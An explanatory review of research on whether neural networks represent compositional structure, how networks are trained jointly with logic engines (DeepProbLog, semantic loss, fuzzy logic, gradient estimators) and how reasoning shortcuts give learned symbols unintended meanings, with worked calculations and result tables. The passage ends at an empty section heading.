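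The weakness of this experiment is that the separate reader network might extract information that the language model itself never uses. So the researchers had GPT-OSS, a model from OpenAI, answer problems from six tasks using the formula's vectors in place of its own. In arithmetic, the model worked out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3. In logic, it chose the conclusion that followed from two premises, and in coding it predicted the output of a short Python program. The three language tasks were to put a sentence into the passive, change it from past to present tense, and turn it into a yes/no question. The researchers replaced the vectors for every token of the problem in all 25 layers, leaving only those for the instructions and worked examples unchanged.

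GPT-OSS normally scored 76% on logic, 94% on passives and above 96% on the other tasks. With the best roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the normal score on every task. The researchers wrote these roles by hand for each task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in list x". The best version also assumed that each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones. The test counted correct answers, not agreement with GPT-OSS's usual answers, so on the logic problems the model could have made about as many mistakes as before but on different questions.

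### Moving a word by arithmetic

If a representation is a sum of parts, it should be possible to change one part without changing the others. To test this on "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" as an adjective describing the object and added its vector for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS should then behave as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Similarly, changing the 3 to an 8 in the representation of −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. The researchers tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each.

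| Edit to GPT-OSS's vectors | Model gives the intended new answer |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an expression | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |
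| Average of all 31 kinds | 90.3% |

Most of these examples are well above the average, so some of the other edits must have worked considerably less well. This is still the best evidence in the study. It addresses the concern that only the total matters by showing that the parts of the sum have separate and predictable effects on what the model does.

Another check tested whether the edits move words between grammatical positions or only between places in the word order. In both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth word to the eighth, but the grammatical change is different. If GPT-OSS represented only word order, an edit made for one sentence should work on the other. Edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentences they were made for.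 On sentences with the same word positions but different grammar, they worked at most 7% of the time when the nouns had prepositional phrases like these, but up to 61% of the time with some relative clauses. GPT-OSS seems to represent grammatical positions, perhaps mixed with word order.

### New pairings

The formula could still amount to Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book. If it has enough adjustable numbers, it can in effect memorize a separate vector for every pairing, with nothing in common between "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues tested for this by leaving out some pairings when they fitted the formula. For example, the fitting data might include "scientist" in other positions but never as a subject. They then checked whether the formula could predict the network's vectors for sentences with a scientist as the subject.

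They compared the results with a generous baseline. Suppose three words in a list are in positions where the formula never saw them. Even if the formula had learned nothing general about positions, it could place all the other words and then guess how to arrange the last three. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible arrangements, so it would be right one time in six.

The formula clearly beat this baseline for nearly every network. The main exception was arithmetic in GPT-OSS. On the data used to tune the method, it got 43% of expressions with two new pairings right, when guessing would get 50%. The other five tasks scored between 94% and 100%. Some of the successes depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than the formula needs. For sentences in three of the language models, this penalty raised accuracy on new pairings from zero to between 86% and 90%. The penalty probably didn't create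 the pattern, though, because the formula failed completely on new pairings in an artificial encoder that gave every pairing an unrelated random vector.

This experiment hid pairings from the formula, but the network had trained on all of them. Networks have a poor record, however, on pairings they have never seen. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that networks would allow this kind of gap and that people wouldn't have it. One possible explanation is that training shapes the vectors only for combinations that occur in the data, so they are orderly for those combinations and unreliable for others.

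Different training can narrow the gap. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a standard network could combine made-up words in new ways about as well as people do. They trained it on a long series of small puzzles in which the meanings of the words kept changing, so memorizing any one meaning didn't help. The choice of puzzles produced this systematicity, which the network's design did not guarantee.

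### Symbols in the processing

DISCOVER describes how a network stores a structure, but not how the network builds or uses it. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied this processing in a larger model, Llama3-70B. They looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, while the model worked out abstract patterns.

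In "cat, dog, cat", the third word repeats the first. A model that has picked up this pattern should continue "sun, pen" with "sun". Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that do this in sequence. Heads in the early layers turn words into abstract variables, such as A and B, based on how the words relate to one another. Heads in the middle layers work out which variable comes next, and heads in the late layers look up the word it stands for. The middle step is close to what a symbolic program does, since it works with A and B whatever the words are.

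*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) begins to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about what would make a network systematic. It describes networks trained from scratch on a similar task. When the vocabulary was small and there were few rules, the networks first relied on simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only after much more training. The network's design did not affect whether these mechanisms appeared. They seem to arise from the training data and from tasks that are hard to do well without something like symbols.

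### Approximate, exact and readable

Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that structured tasks need structured representations, at least in the networks that researchers have examined. But they were too pessimistic about where that structure could come from. Training produced something close to tensor products in GPT-OSS, although nobody had built them in.

McCoy and colleagues favor a view that Smolensky proposed in 1988, that networks come close to being symbol systems but don't fully become them. The edits to GPT-OSS worked about 90% of the time, whereas an ordinary program that moves an adjective does so every time. The shortfall might be noise, or it might be part of what makes networks good at the many features of language that don't follow strict rules. We can't tell which from these experiments, because they only tested tasks that a short program could do perfectly.

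Storing a structure is also different from reasoning correctly with it. GPT-OSS can represent "No polite agents are painters" with every word in its proper place and still draw the wrong conclusion. It got about a quarter of the logic problems wrong, even though the formula fits its representations of them about as well as it fits those for the other tasks.

The formula also doesn't make the model readable in the way a rule is. Although it fits on one line, it depends on millions of constants. For the Python task, it has 3,771 roles, each with its own vector. W turns 5,000 products into a vector of 2,880 numbers, which takes about 14 million weights, and each of the 25 layers has its own set. People also had to guess the roles before the method could find them, which was feasible only because they already understood the tasks. A researcher could then use the formula to check whether GPT-OSS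 has recorded "polite" as describing the economists or the tourists, but would need a different method to find out why it chose the wrong conclusion in a logic problem.

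## Why is it hard to train a network and a logic engine together?

A language model can represent two premises correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. It could instead pass the premises to a logic engine, which doesn't make that kind of mistake, and the network would then only have to supply the right symbols. But the network has to learn which symbols to supply, and the training data often include only the correct final answer. It is hard to work out from a wrong answer how to correct each of the network's weights.

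### Small changes and yes-or-no rules

Gradient descent calculates how the error would change if a weight moved slightly. The digit addition task, restricted to the digits 0 and 1, shows how a rule interferes with this. Suppose the network receives two pictures, a and b, and gives a probability of 0.4 that a shows a 1 and 0.3 that b does. The correct sum is 1.

Gradient descent can't train the network if we simply add the likelier reading of each picture. Both readings are 0, so the sum is 0, which is wrong. Suppose a small change to one weight raises the first probability from 0.4 to 0.41. The likelier reading is still 0, so the error is unchanged. Because the slope of the error is zero, gradient descent doesn't change the weight. The error stays the same until the probability passes 0.5, where it drops all at once.

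### Adding up the possibilities

The error becomes smooth if we ask how probable the right sum is. A sum of 1 can come about in two ways, as 0 and 1 or as 1 and 0:

P(sum = 1) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46

The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, −ln 0.46 ≈ 0.78. It would be zero if the network's outputs gave the right sum a probability of 1.

To find the gradient, write p for P(a=1), q for P(b=1) and S for the probability of the right sum. Then S = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q), and its slope with respect to p is 1 − 2q, or 0.4. The loss is −ln S, so

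dL/dp = −(1 − 2q) / S = −0.4 / 0.46 ≈ −0.87

The minus sign means that raising p lowers the loss, so gradient descent raises p. If p rises to 0.5, for example, S becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.69. The same calculation for q gives −0.2 / 0.46 ≈ −0.43. Both probabilities rise at first, but the gradient for p is twice as large because b looks more like a 0, which means a is probably the 1. Once p passes 0.5, the gradient for q changes sign and q starts to fall.

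If b is really the 1, the network learns the wrong thing, and nothing in this example shows the mistake. Other examples have to correct it, which they can do because the same network reads every picture. For instance, a sum of 0 is possible only if both pictures show a 0.

The signal also vanishes when q is exactly 0.5, because 1 − 2q is then zero and a sum of 1 gives no information about which way to move p. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, describe an experiment with the same mathematics, in which two networks were given pictures of two coins and learned only from whether the coins showed the same side. Training found no solution in 56 of 100 runs. With ten extra examples that also labeled one coin as heads or tails, the failure rate fell to 7%. The flat spot at 0.5 may be one reason for the failures, although the networks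 also had to learn which coin to look at.

### Turning a program into arithmetic

DeepProbLog automates this calculation for logic programs in general. It first finds the part of the program relevant to the question, so for a sum of 1 it discards the digits 2 to 9. It rewrites that part as a formula of ANDs and ORs, which here is "a is 0 and b is 1, or a is 1 and b is 0". It then compiles the formula into a circuit, replaces each AND with multiplication and each OR with addition, and fills in the network's probabilities.

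The compiling step is necessary because the replacement gives the wrong probability for most formulas. For example, "a is 1 or b is 1" would become 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which counts the case of two 1s twice. The correct probability is 0.58. The compiler has to rearrange the formula so that any two alternatives joined by OR can't both be true and parts joined by AND never share a symbol.

The same circuit also produces the gradient, because every number in it can carry its own slope. With respect to p, "a is 1" enters as (0.4, 1) and "a is 0" as (0.6, −1), while the slopes for b are zero. Multiplying by the product rule from calculus gives (0.18, −0.3) for one case and (0.28, 0.7) for the other. They add up to (0.46, 0.4), the probability and slope found above. The chain rule then connects the loss to any weight θ in the network:

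dL/dθ = dL/dS × Σᵢ (∂S/∂pᵢ × ∂pᵢ/∂θ)

The circuit supplies the middle factor, and ordinary network training supplies the last one.

With 30,000 training examples of single-digit addition, DeepProbLog reached 97.2% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for a pure network. With 300 examples, DeepProbLog reached 67.2% and the pure network 23.6%, though DeepProbLog's results varied widely between runs. The probabilities also help with bad data. When Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 80% of the sums with random numbers, the pure network's accuracy fell to 8.8%. A DeepProbLog program that allowed for random labels still reached 73.2%, and it estimated the share of bad labels almost exactly.

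### Logic as a training penalty

DeepProbLog needs its logic program to produce every answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, use logic only during training, as a penalty on outputs that are likely to break a rule. For a rule α and a network whose outputs are the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the semantic loss is

L(α, p) ∝ −log Σ_{x ⊨ α} [ ∏_{i true in x} pᵢ × ∏_{i false in x} (1 − pᵢ) ]

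Here x assigns true or false to every output, and x ⊨ α means that x satisfies the rule. The formula multiplies the probabilities within each permitted case, adds the products and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. For the rule "exactly one of a and b is a 1", the penalty is again −ln 0.46. A training program multiplies the penalty by a chosen weight and adds it to the network's ordinary loss.

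The semantic loss also works on unlabeled pictures, because every picture belongs to exactly one class even if nobody has recorded which. With 100 labeled digits and thousands of unlabeled ones, it raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. Only part of that gain can be attributed to logic, since an older penalty that just discourages uncertain predictions reached 96.3%. When every picture was labeled, the semantic loss made no real difference.

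It mattered more when the answer had a complicated structure. In one test, a network had to mark the edges of a shortest path through a small grid with some connections missing. In another, it had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi from that person's ranking of six others.

| | Whole answer correct | Individual outputs correct | Answer obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path, plain network | 5.6% | 85.9% | 7.0% |
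| Grid path, with semantic loss | 28.5% | 83.1% | 69.9% |
| Sushi ranking, plain network | 1.0% | 75.8% | 2.7% |
| Sushi ranking, with semantic loss | 13.6% | 72.4% | 55.3% |

The plain network usually got most of the edges right, but the edges it chose seldom formed a path. Adding the penalty made valid paths ten times as common, but 30% of the network's answers still weren't paths. A penalty discourages a network from breaking rules during training but doesn't prevent it from breaking them afterwards.

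### What the counting costs

DeepProbLog and the semantic loss both depend on weighted model counting. In logic, a "model" of a formula is an assignment of values to its variables that makes the formula true. Weighted model counting gives each model a weight, here the product of the probabilities of its values, and adds up the weights. Our example has two models, with weights 0.18 and 0.28.

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a summary of discussions at a French research workshop, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that exact weighted model counting is #P-hard. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems that involve counting solutions rather than determining whether one exists. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. The running time of every known method for such problems explodes in the worst case,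 and most computer scientists doubt that a method without this limitation exists.

Compiling a circuit moves this work to an earlier step without removing it. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the formula. In the experiments by Manhaeve and colleagues, preparing and compiling a single-digit sum took about 0.01 seconds, and evaluating it took 0.002. For a simplified poker game, their largest program, the figures were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. Reusing circuits helps a lot, since single-digit addition needs only 19 of them, one for each possible sum. Still, the time needed to train a system to sort lists with full accuracy rose from 11 seconds with two-item training lists to 245 seconds with six-item ones.

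The DeepLog experiments showed that carrying avoids this growth in addition problems. The table shows how many cases a program would face if it listed whole numbers and how many it would face if it worked column by column.

| Digits in each number | All combinations of digits | Combinations giving the commonest sum | Cases when carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
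| 4 | 100 million | 10,000 | 700 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10 billion | 1,900 |

The first column has 100 possible pairs of digits. Every later column has 200 cases, because the carry from the previous column is either 0 or 1. Carrying works because this one bit holds everything about the earlier columns that affects the next column.

Most rules don't have such a convenient summary. Suppose ten pictures must show ten different symbols. Partway through, a program has to track which of the 1,024 possible sets of symbols has already appeared. With twenty symbols, there are over a million sets. The sushi rankings have this structure, because no two kinds can share a place. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that calculating totals of this kind is #P-hard, even though finding a single permitted arrangement is easy. So good results on long additions are weak evidence that a method will work with other rules.

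### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic avoids the counting. It gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and calculates the truth of a compound statement directly from its parts. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, proposed training networks this way, with a network supplying the truth values of basic statements such as "this picture shows a 9". A longer paper with the same main title, *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), recommends these formulas:

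- NOT a = 1 − a
- a AND b = ab
- a OR b = a + b − ab
- IF a THEN b = 1 − a + ab

All of them are smooth, and a program needs to apply each only once for every place it occurs in a rule. "For all" becomes a kind of average:

1 − [ (1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)^k ]^(1/k)

A larger k makes the average stricter. Three statements with truth values of 1, 1 and 0.4 give 0.8 when k is 1 and 0.52 when k is 5. As k grows, the result approaches 0.4, the value of the least true statement.

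However, the fuzzy formulas can give different truth values to logically equivalent rules. We can write "exactly one of a and b is a 1" as "a and not b, or b and not a". With our probabilities as truth values, this gives 0.28 + 0.18 − 0.28 × 0.18 ≈ 0.41. We can also write it as "a or b, but not both", which gives 0.58 × 0.88 ≈ 0.51. The two versions are equivalent in ordinary logic, and the true probability is 0.46. The way a programmer words a rule therefore changes what the network learns. The semantic loss doesn't have this defect, because logically equivalent rules have the same models.

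Other fuzzy formulas distort in other ways. De Smet and De Raedt use the rule that someone is happy only if they have coffee or a publication. In Łukasiewicz logic, a type of fuzzy logic, OR adds the truth values and stops at 1. If "has coffee" and "has a publication" are each half true, the rule is therefore fully satisfied, even though the person may have neither. The gradient is then zero, so a network that has learned nothing about either gets no correction. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to build a fuzzy alternative to compare with their semantic loss. One way of writing their rule gave a value of 1 for every network output, and another stayed within 0.01 of 1.

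Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen found in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) that many popular fuzzy formulas are bad for learning. If "for all" takes the minimum truth value, only one example at a time receives a correction. For the rule that all ravens are black, that example might well be an exception, such as a raven painted red. The Łukasiewicz version of "for all" is worse because, for n statements, it has a usable gradient for only 1/n! of the possible inputs, or about one in 3.6 million for ten statements.

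Even a good gradient can push the network in an unwanted direction. In an example from the same paper, the rule is that any part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. The network is 90% confident that one object is a chair and 95% confident that a second object is part of it, but gives "cushion" only 50% and "armrest" 10%. The strongest gradient, 0.77, raises the confidence in "cushion", as it should. But gradients of about 0.4 also lower the confidence in the chair and in the connection between the objects, because the rule doesn't apply if there is no chair. In the paper's experiments, the combinations of formulas that helped learning most did not obey the usual laws of logic.

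The method can still be useful despite these distortions. In *Logic Tensor Networks*, a network learned to classify iris flowers with nearly perfect accuracy while the measured truth of its rules was only a little above 0.8. This can happen because a flower with a truth value of 0.7 for the right species counts as correct. Fuzzy logic seems best for guiding a network toward sensible answers, but a bad fit when someone needs the exact consequences of a rule.

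### Guesses and corrections

The remaining methods leave the logic exact and change how the network learns from it. Sampling is the simplest. A program draws random readings of the two pictures according to the network's probabilities and applies the rule to each draw. In our example, 28% of draws are 1 and 0, 18% are 0 and 1, and the other 54% give the wrong sum. REINFORCE, a standard sampling method, estimates the slope of S by averaging a contribution from each draw. A draw of 1 and 0 contributes 1/0.4 = 2.5, a draw of 0 and 1 contributes −1/0.6 ≈ −1.67, and a failure contributes nothing. The average is 0.28 × 2.5 − 0.18 × 1.67 = 0.4, the slope we calculated before.

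But no single draw is close to 0.4, so the estimate is noisy unless the program makes many draws. Success also becomes rare as problems grow. If an untrained network gives every digit the same probability, random readings of two four-digit numbers produce the right sum at most once in 10,000 draws. Marra and colleagues describe two improvements. IndeCateR gives estimates that are right on average but less noisy than REINFORCE's. EXAL draws explanations of the known answer and reweights them.

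Surrogate gradients suit programs that search for a single best answer, such as the shortest route on a map. The true gradient of such an answer is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the length of a road usually leaves the best route the same. Black-box differentiation therefore runs the search again with altered inputs and uses the difference between the answers in place of the gradient. Another method, I-MLE, compares the best answers to several perturbed versions of the problem. Both methods work with an unmodified solver but must run it more than once for each training example.

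Abductive learning does not need a gradient for the logic. "Abduction" means reasoning from an observation back to facts that would explain it. Suppose the network's likeliest readings are 0 and 0, but the correct sum is 1. The logic engine finds two pairs of readings that fit the sum, 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. It could choose 1 and 0, which has the higher probability, 0.28 against 0.18. The network then trains on those readings as if a person had labeled the pictures. If the engine chooses wrongly early in training, the network trains on wrong labels, which can reinforce its mistakes.

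A method called EM-NeSy reduces this danger by keeping both corrections. Given that the sum is 1, the chance that a is the 1 is 0.28/0.46, or about 61%. The network trains on a label that is 61% "one" and 39% "zero". The usual loss for such a label has the gradient

−0.61 / 0.4 + 0.39 / 0.6 ≈ −0.87

This is the same number that we got by differentiating through the rule. Marra and colleagues report that EM-NeSy always recovers the standard gradient if the logic engine's probabilities are exact, which explains the match. They list the idea that the symbolic part must be differentiable among the field's misconceptions. Our calculation supports them, since the engine only had to output how likely each correction was, and any program that can do this will work. So LeCun's objection that discrete symbols don't suit gradient descent is too strong, because only the network has to be differentiable.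 But those probabilities still have to be calculated or estimated, so the computational burden of counting remains.

### Must the symbols be independent?

Every calculation so far has multiplied the probabilities for a and b, which treats the two readings as independent. This can prevent a network from representing what it has learned. Suppose the sum is 1 but both pictures are too blurred to read. The right conclusion is a 50% chance of 1 and 0 and a 50% chance of 0 and 1. A network with separate outputs can't represent this. If it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each picture, independence implies a 25% chance of each of the four combinations, including two that the sum rules out. It can make a sum of 1 certain only by committing fully to one of the two valid combinations, with no evidence for that choice.

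Marra and colleagues reply that the designers of particular systems choose to assume independence. In DeepProbLog, a program can make two symbols depend on a shared cause, and other systems represent the probabilities of whole combinations. Neurosymbolic systems are therefore not bound to have the problem, but avoiding it can require many more probabilities. Eight digits treated as independent need 80, while a full table of their combinations needs 100 million. Practical systems therefore have to assume that most symbols affect one another only through a few connections, and someone has to choose or learn those connections.

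### Approximation and speed

The workshop summary gives a similar reply about scale, arguing that although exact inference can remain hard, this doesn't show that all neurosymbolic methods are too slow. Some counting programs can stop early and report bounds. In our example, a program that had checked only "1 and 0" and "0 and 0" could report that the probability of the right sum is between 0.28 and 0.58. Another method, A-NeSI, trains a second network to imitate the logic engine, so later answers are fast but approximate.

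The largest example Marra and colleagues give is protein design, where training has handled several thousand interacting amino acids at once. The method replaces one enormous total with many small calculations of how likely each amino acid is, given the others. This works well when the training data contain the correct value of every symbol, as they do when a protein's sequence is known. It would help much less with digit addition, where the values of the individual digits are hidden.

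*Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of software affects training time. It compared DeepProbLog with Scallop, which uses a similar kind of logic program, and DomiKnowS, which treats rules as constraints on the network's outputs. The figures are in milliseconds per example, averaged over five runs.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
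|---|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten digits | 5.8 | 6.5 | 37.7 |
| Learn who is a person and where they work | 20.7 | 1.5 | 14.9 |
| Learn properties of lists of numbers | 5.5 | 0.9 | 77.5 |
| Answer a question about a picture | 755.1 | 13.2 | 81.0 |

On digit addition, DeepProbLog was slightly faster than Scallop, but on the last task it took 57 times as long. That task was to decide whether a red shape was above a blue circle in each of a set of simple computer-generated pictures with a few other shapes. Any two objects might satisfy the condition, and several pairs might do so at once, so exact inference has many overlapping cases to separate. The pictures alone can't explain the difference, because Scallop's time only doubled between the first task and the last.

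Scallop is written in a fast programming language, but it can also save time by keeping only the k most probable ways of reaching an answer. With k set to 1, it would keep the 0.28 in our example and ignore the 0.18. The gradient for p would then be −2.5 instead of −0.87. This carries the same risk as choosing a single correction in abductive learning. These measurements covered only speed and memory, so they don't show whether the faster systems learned as well as the slower ones.

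All four tasks are also very small. For a survey of the field, *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025) screened 172 papers from leading conferences and found that researchers tend to test new methods on artificial tasks designed around those methods' strengths. They left such tasks out of their own comparisons because they considered them unsuitable.

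## Why do the symbols end up meaning the wrong thing?

A neural network and a logic engine can train together, obey every rule and get every training example right, even though the symbols passed between them have the wrong meanings. If the task is to add digits shown in pictures, for example, the rule of addition determines what follows if a picture shows a 3, but contains nothing about what a 3 looks like. The network has to learn that from the final answers, and several readings of the pictures may fit those answers equally well.

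This is a modern form of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. He asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything beyond their relations to one another, and compared the problem to learning Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese words. In a hybrid system, the neural network is supposed to link the symbols to the world by labelling a picture "3" or "pedestrian", for example. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews reasoning shortcuts, which are solutions that satisfy every rule and training answer but give the symbols unintended meanings.

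### Counting the meanings that fit

Suppose a hybrid trains on pictures of the digits 0 to 3, but only in two pairs, a 0 with a 3 and a 1 with a 2, which both have the sum 3. The network reads each picture separately, and for simplicity we assume it reads all pictures of the same digit the same way. It could read each digit as a 0, 1, 2 or 3, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments of meanings.

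The readings for 0 and 3 have to add up to 3, so they can be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. The readings for 1 and 2 have the same four options. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 assignments that fit the training data perfectly, and 15 of them are shortcuts. The training loss is the same for all 16, so minimizing it by gradient descent doesn't single out the correct one.

Training on different sums would help, but adding more pictures of the same two sums wouldn't. If training also includes 0 + 0 = 0, the network must read a 0 as 0 and therefore a 3 as 3, which leaves four assignments. Adding 1 + 1 = 2 determines the other two digits, leaving only the intended assignment.

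In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) analyze the same puzzle but also require different digits to get different readings. Eight assignments still fit the two original sums. One swaps 1 and 2, and a network that learned it would get every training sum right but answer 4 for 1 + 1.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a general way to count shortcuts:

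number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1[ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data ] − 1

Here g is the true list of symbols in an example, such as "1 and 2", and β is the rule that turns symbols into an answer. Each α is one way the network might reassign the symbols. The bracket is 1 if α gives the right answer on every training example and 0 otherwise. The final −1 removes the intended assignment from the count.

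The number of shortcuts depends heavily on which reassignments the network can learn. Suppose the task is to determine whether two pictures, each of a 0 or a 1, show different digits. A network that processes each picture separately has one shortcut, which is to swap 0 and 1 throughout. A network that processes the pair together has 15, even if training covers every combination, because it can label a digit differently depending on the digit next to it.

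The same thing happens in practice. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained hybrids on digit addition, with every pair of digits in the data, and kept 30 models per method that fit the sums almost perfectly. When the network processed both pictures together, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models learned a shortcut, as did 82.9% of those using the semantic loss and all of those using logic tensor networks. None of the models learned a shortcut when the network processed each picture separately.

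### Calling everything zero

Marra and colleagues describe a version of digit addition with almost no supervision. The system sees three unlabeled pictures of digits and is told only that the first two digits add up to the third. Reading every picture as a 0 satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

If the examples cover every sum up to 9, this is the only shortcut for a network that reads pictures separately. The reading for 2 has to be twice the reading for 1, the reading for 3 three times as large, and so on up to 9. No reading can exceed 9, so the reading for 1 must be 0 or 1. A single labeled picture of a 1 would therefore fix the problem. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes such trivial solutions from swapped meanings, and describes the trivial solutions as a particular problem when the rules provide most of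 the supervision.

### A pedestrian who counts as a red light

The best-known example of a reasoning shortcut, from the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues, is a self-driving car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. The car learns only from whether stopping was correct. Suppose its network learns to report "red light" for both. The designers then reuse the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that in an emergency the vehicle may go if there are no pedestrians.

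| What is on the road | Symbol the network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go (should stop) |
| Red light and pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go (should stop) |

Under the ordinary rule the car acts correctly in all four cases, so no amount of ordinary driving data would reveal the mistake. But its explanations would be wrong all along, since it would report stopping for a red light when there was only a pedestrian.

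Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their later review that shortcuts do no harm as long as the rules and conditions stay the same and nobody relies on the symbols. In one example, a game-playing program must collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. It can swap the two symbols and still play perfectly. The swap matters only if a later task requires only one of the objects. But reuse and readable explanations are two of the main reasons for building a hybrid.

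### Right answers from wrong symbols

The 2023 experiments also measured how much a system's scores for answers and for symbols can differ. One task was digit addition with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs in the training data, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. A system trained on these pairs can mistake even digits for odd ones and still get the sum right, because a sum such as 12 can come from 4 and 8 or from 5 and 7. In the other task, the system had to choose among four driving actions from real dashcam pictures, using 21 yes-or-no symbols such as whether the road was clear. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 100.

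| Task and method | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Even and odd sums, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd sums, semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even and odd sums, logic tensor networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog with labeled symbols | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so a symbol score near zero means the networks were consistently wrong. They had learned to tell the digits apart well enough to get the sums right, but gave them the wrong labels. All three methods process each picture separately, so doing that isn't enough to prevent this error when the training data leave out so many pairs.

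The driving result is less clear-cut. Even a network trained directly on the symbol labels scored only 60.3 on symbols, partly because the labels for left turns were poor. Shortcuts can therefore explain the gap between 39 and 60, but not the remaining gap to 100.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks prone to shortcuts, with tools for scoring symbols and counting the shortcuts in a task. The paper concluded that getting good symbols was "a far-from-solved problem" for both hybrids and purely neural models. Because the tasks in rsbench were chosen for being prone to shortcuts, they can't show how common shortcuts are elsewhere, and the later review says it is hard to judge how often they occur in real applications.

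Takemura and colleagues later used eight of the suite's tasks to test a program that searches for shortcuts before training. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the suite in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* to cover rules that language models write from ordinary descriptions. They gave the models every symbol's name and meaning in advance, so their good results are about writing rules and don't address the grounding problem.

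### When can shortcuts be ruled out?

The simplest safe case is a rule in which every answer has only one possible cause. If A and B are each 0 or 1, then 2A + B is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each result identifies both values. "A or B" is true in three cases, so you can't tell from a true answer which one occurred. Most driving rules are like "A or B", because a car has many reasons to stop.

A weaker condition is enough if the same network reads each picture separately. No shortcut is possible if training includes, for each symbol, an example in which every picture shows that symbol, and each of these examples has a different answer. Digit addition meets this condition because d + d = 2d, which identifies d. This explains why networks trained on ordinary digit sums learn to read individual digits so well. The coin task that DeepProbLog often failed doesn't meet it, because two heads and two tails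 both count as "the same side", so swapping heads and tails everywhere doesn't change any of the answers.

The review by Marconato and colleagues cites a proof that, under this condition, enough training data will make the symbols as accurate as desired, but the amount needed can be large. With k pictures per example, the bound on the number of examples grows at least as fast as 1/εᵏ, where ε is the permitted error rate. Halving ε multiplies the bound by at least four with two pictures per example, and by at least 256 with eight.

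If the count of shortcuts is zero, any network that fits the answers perfectly must have the right symbols. This result holds for DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and some kinds of fuzzy logic, in which a network can't do better by hedging between symbols that lead to different answers. It assumes that the rules are correct and that each picture determines its symbols.

Checking whether the count is zero can be hard. Takemura and colleagues show that the obvious test, swapping each pair of symbols in turn, misses some shortcuts. Suppose the symbols are 0, 1 and 2, and the rule is that each picture shows the number after the one in the previous picture, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two symbols breaks the rule, but replacing every symbol with the next one still satisfies it.

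Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The program by Takemura and colleagues took about half a second on tasks with 21 network outputs, although it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts. Requiring different outputs to have different meanings removed every shortcut in only two of the eight tasks.

### Labeling the symbols

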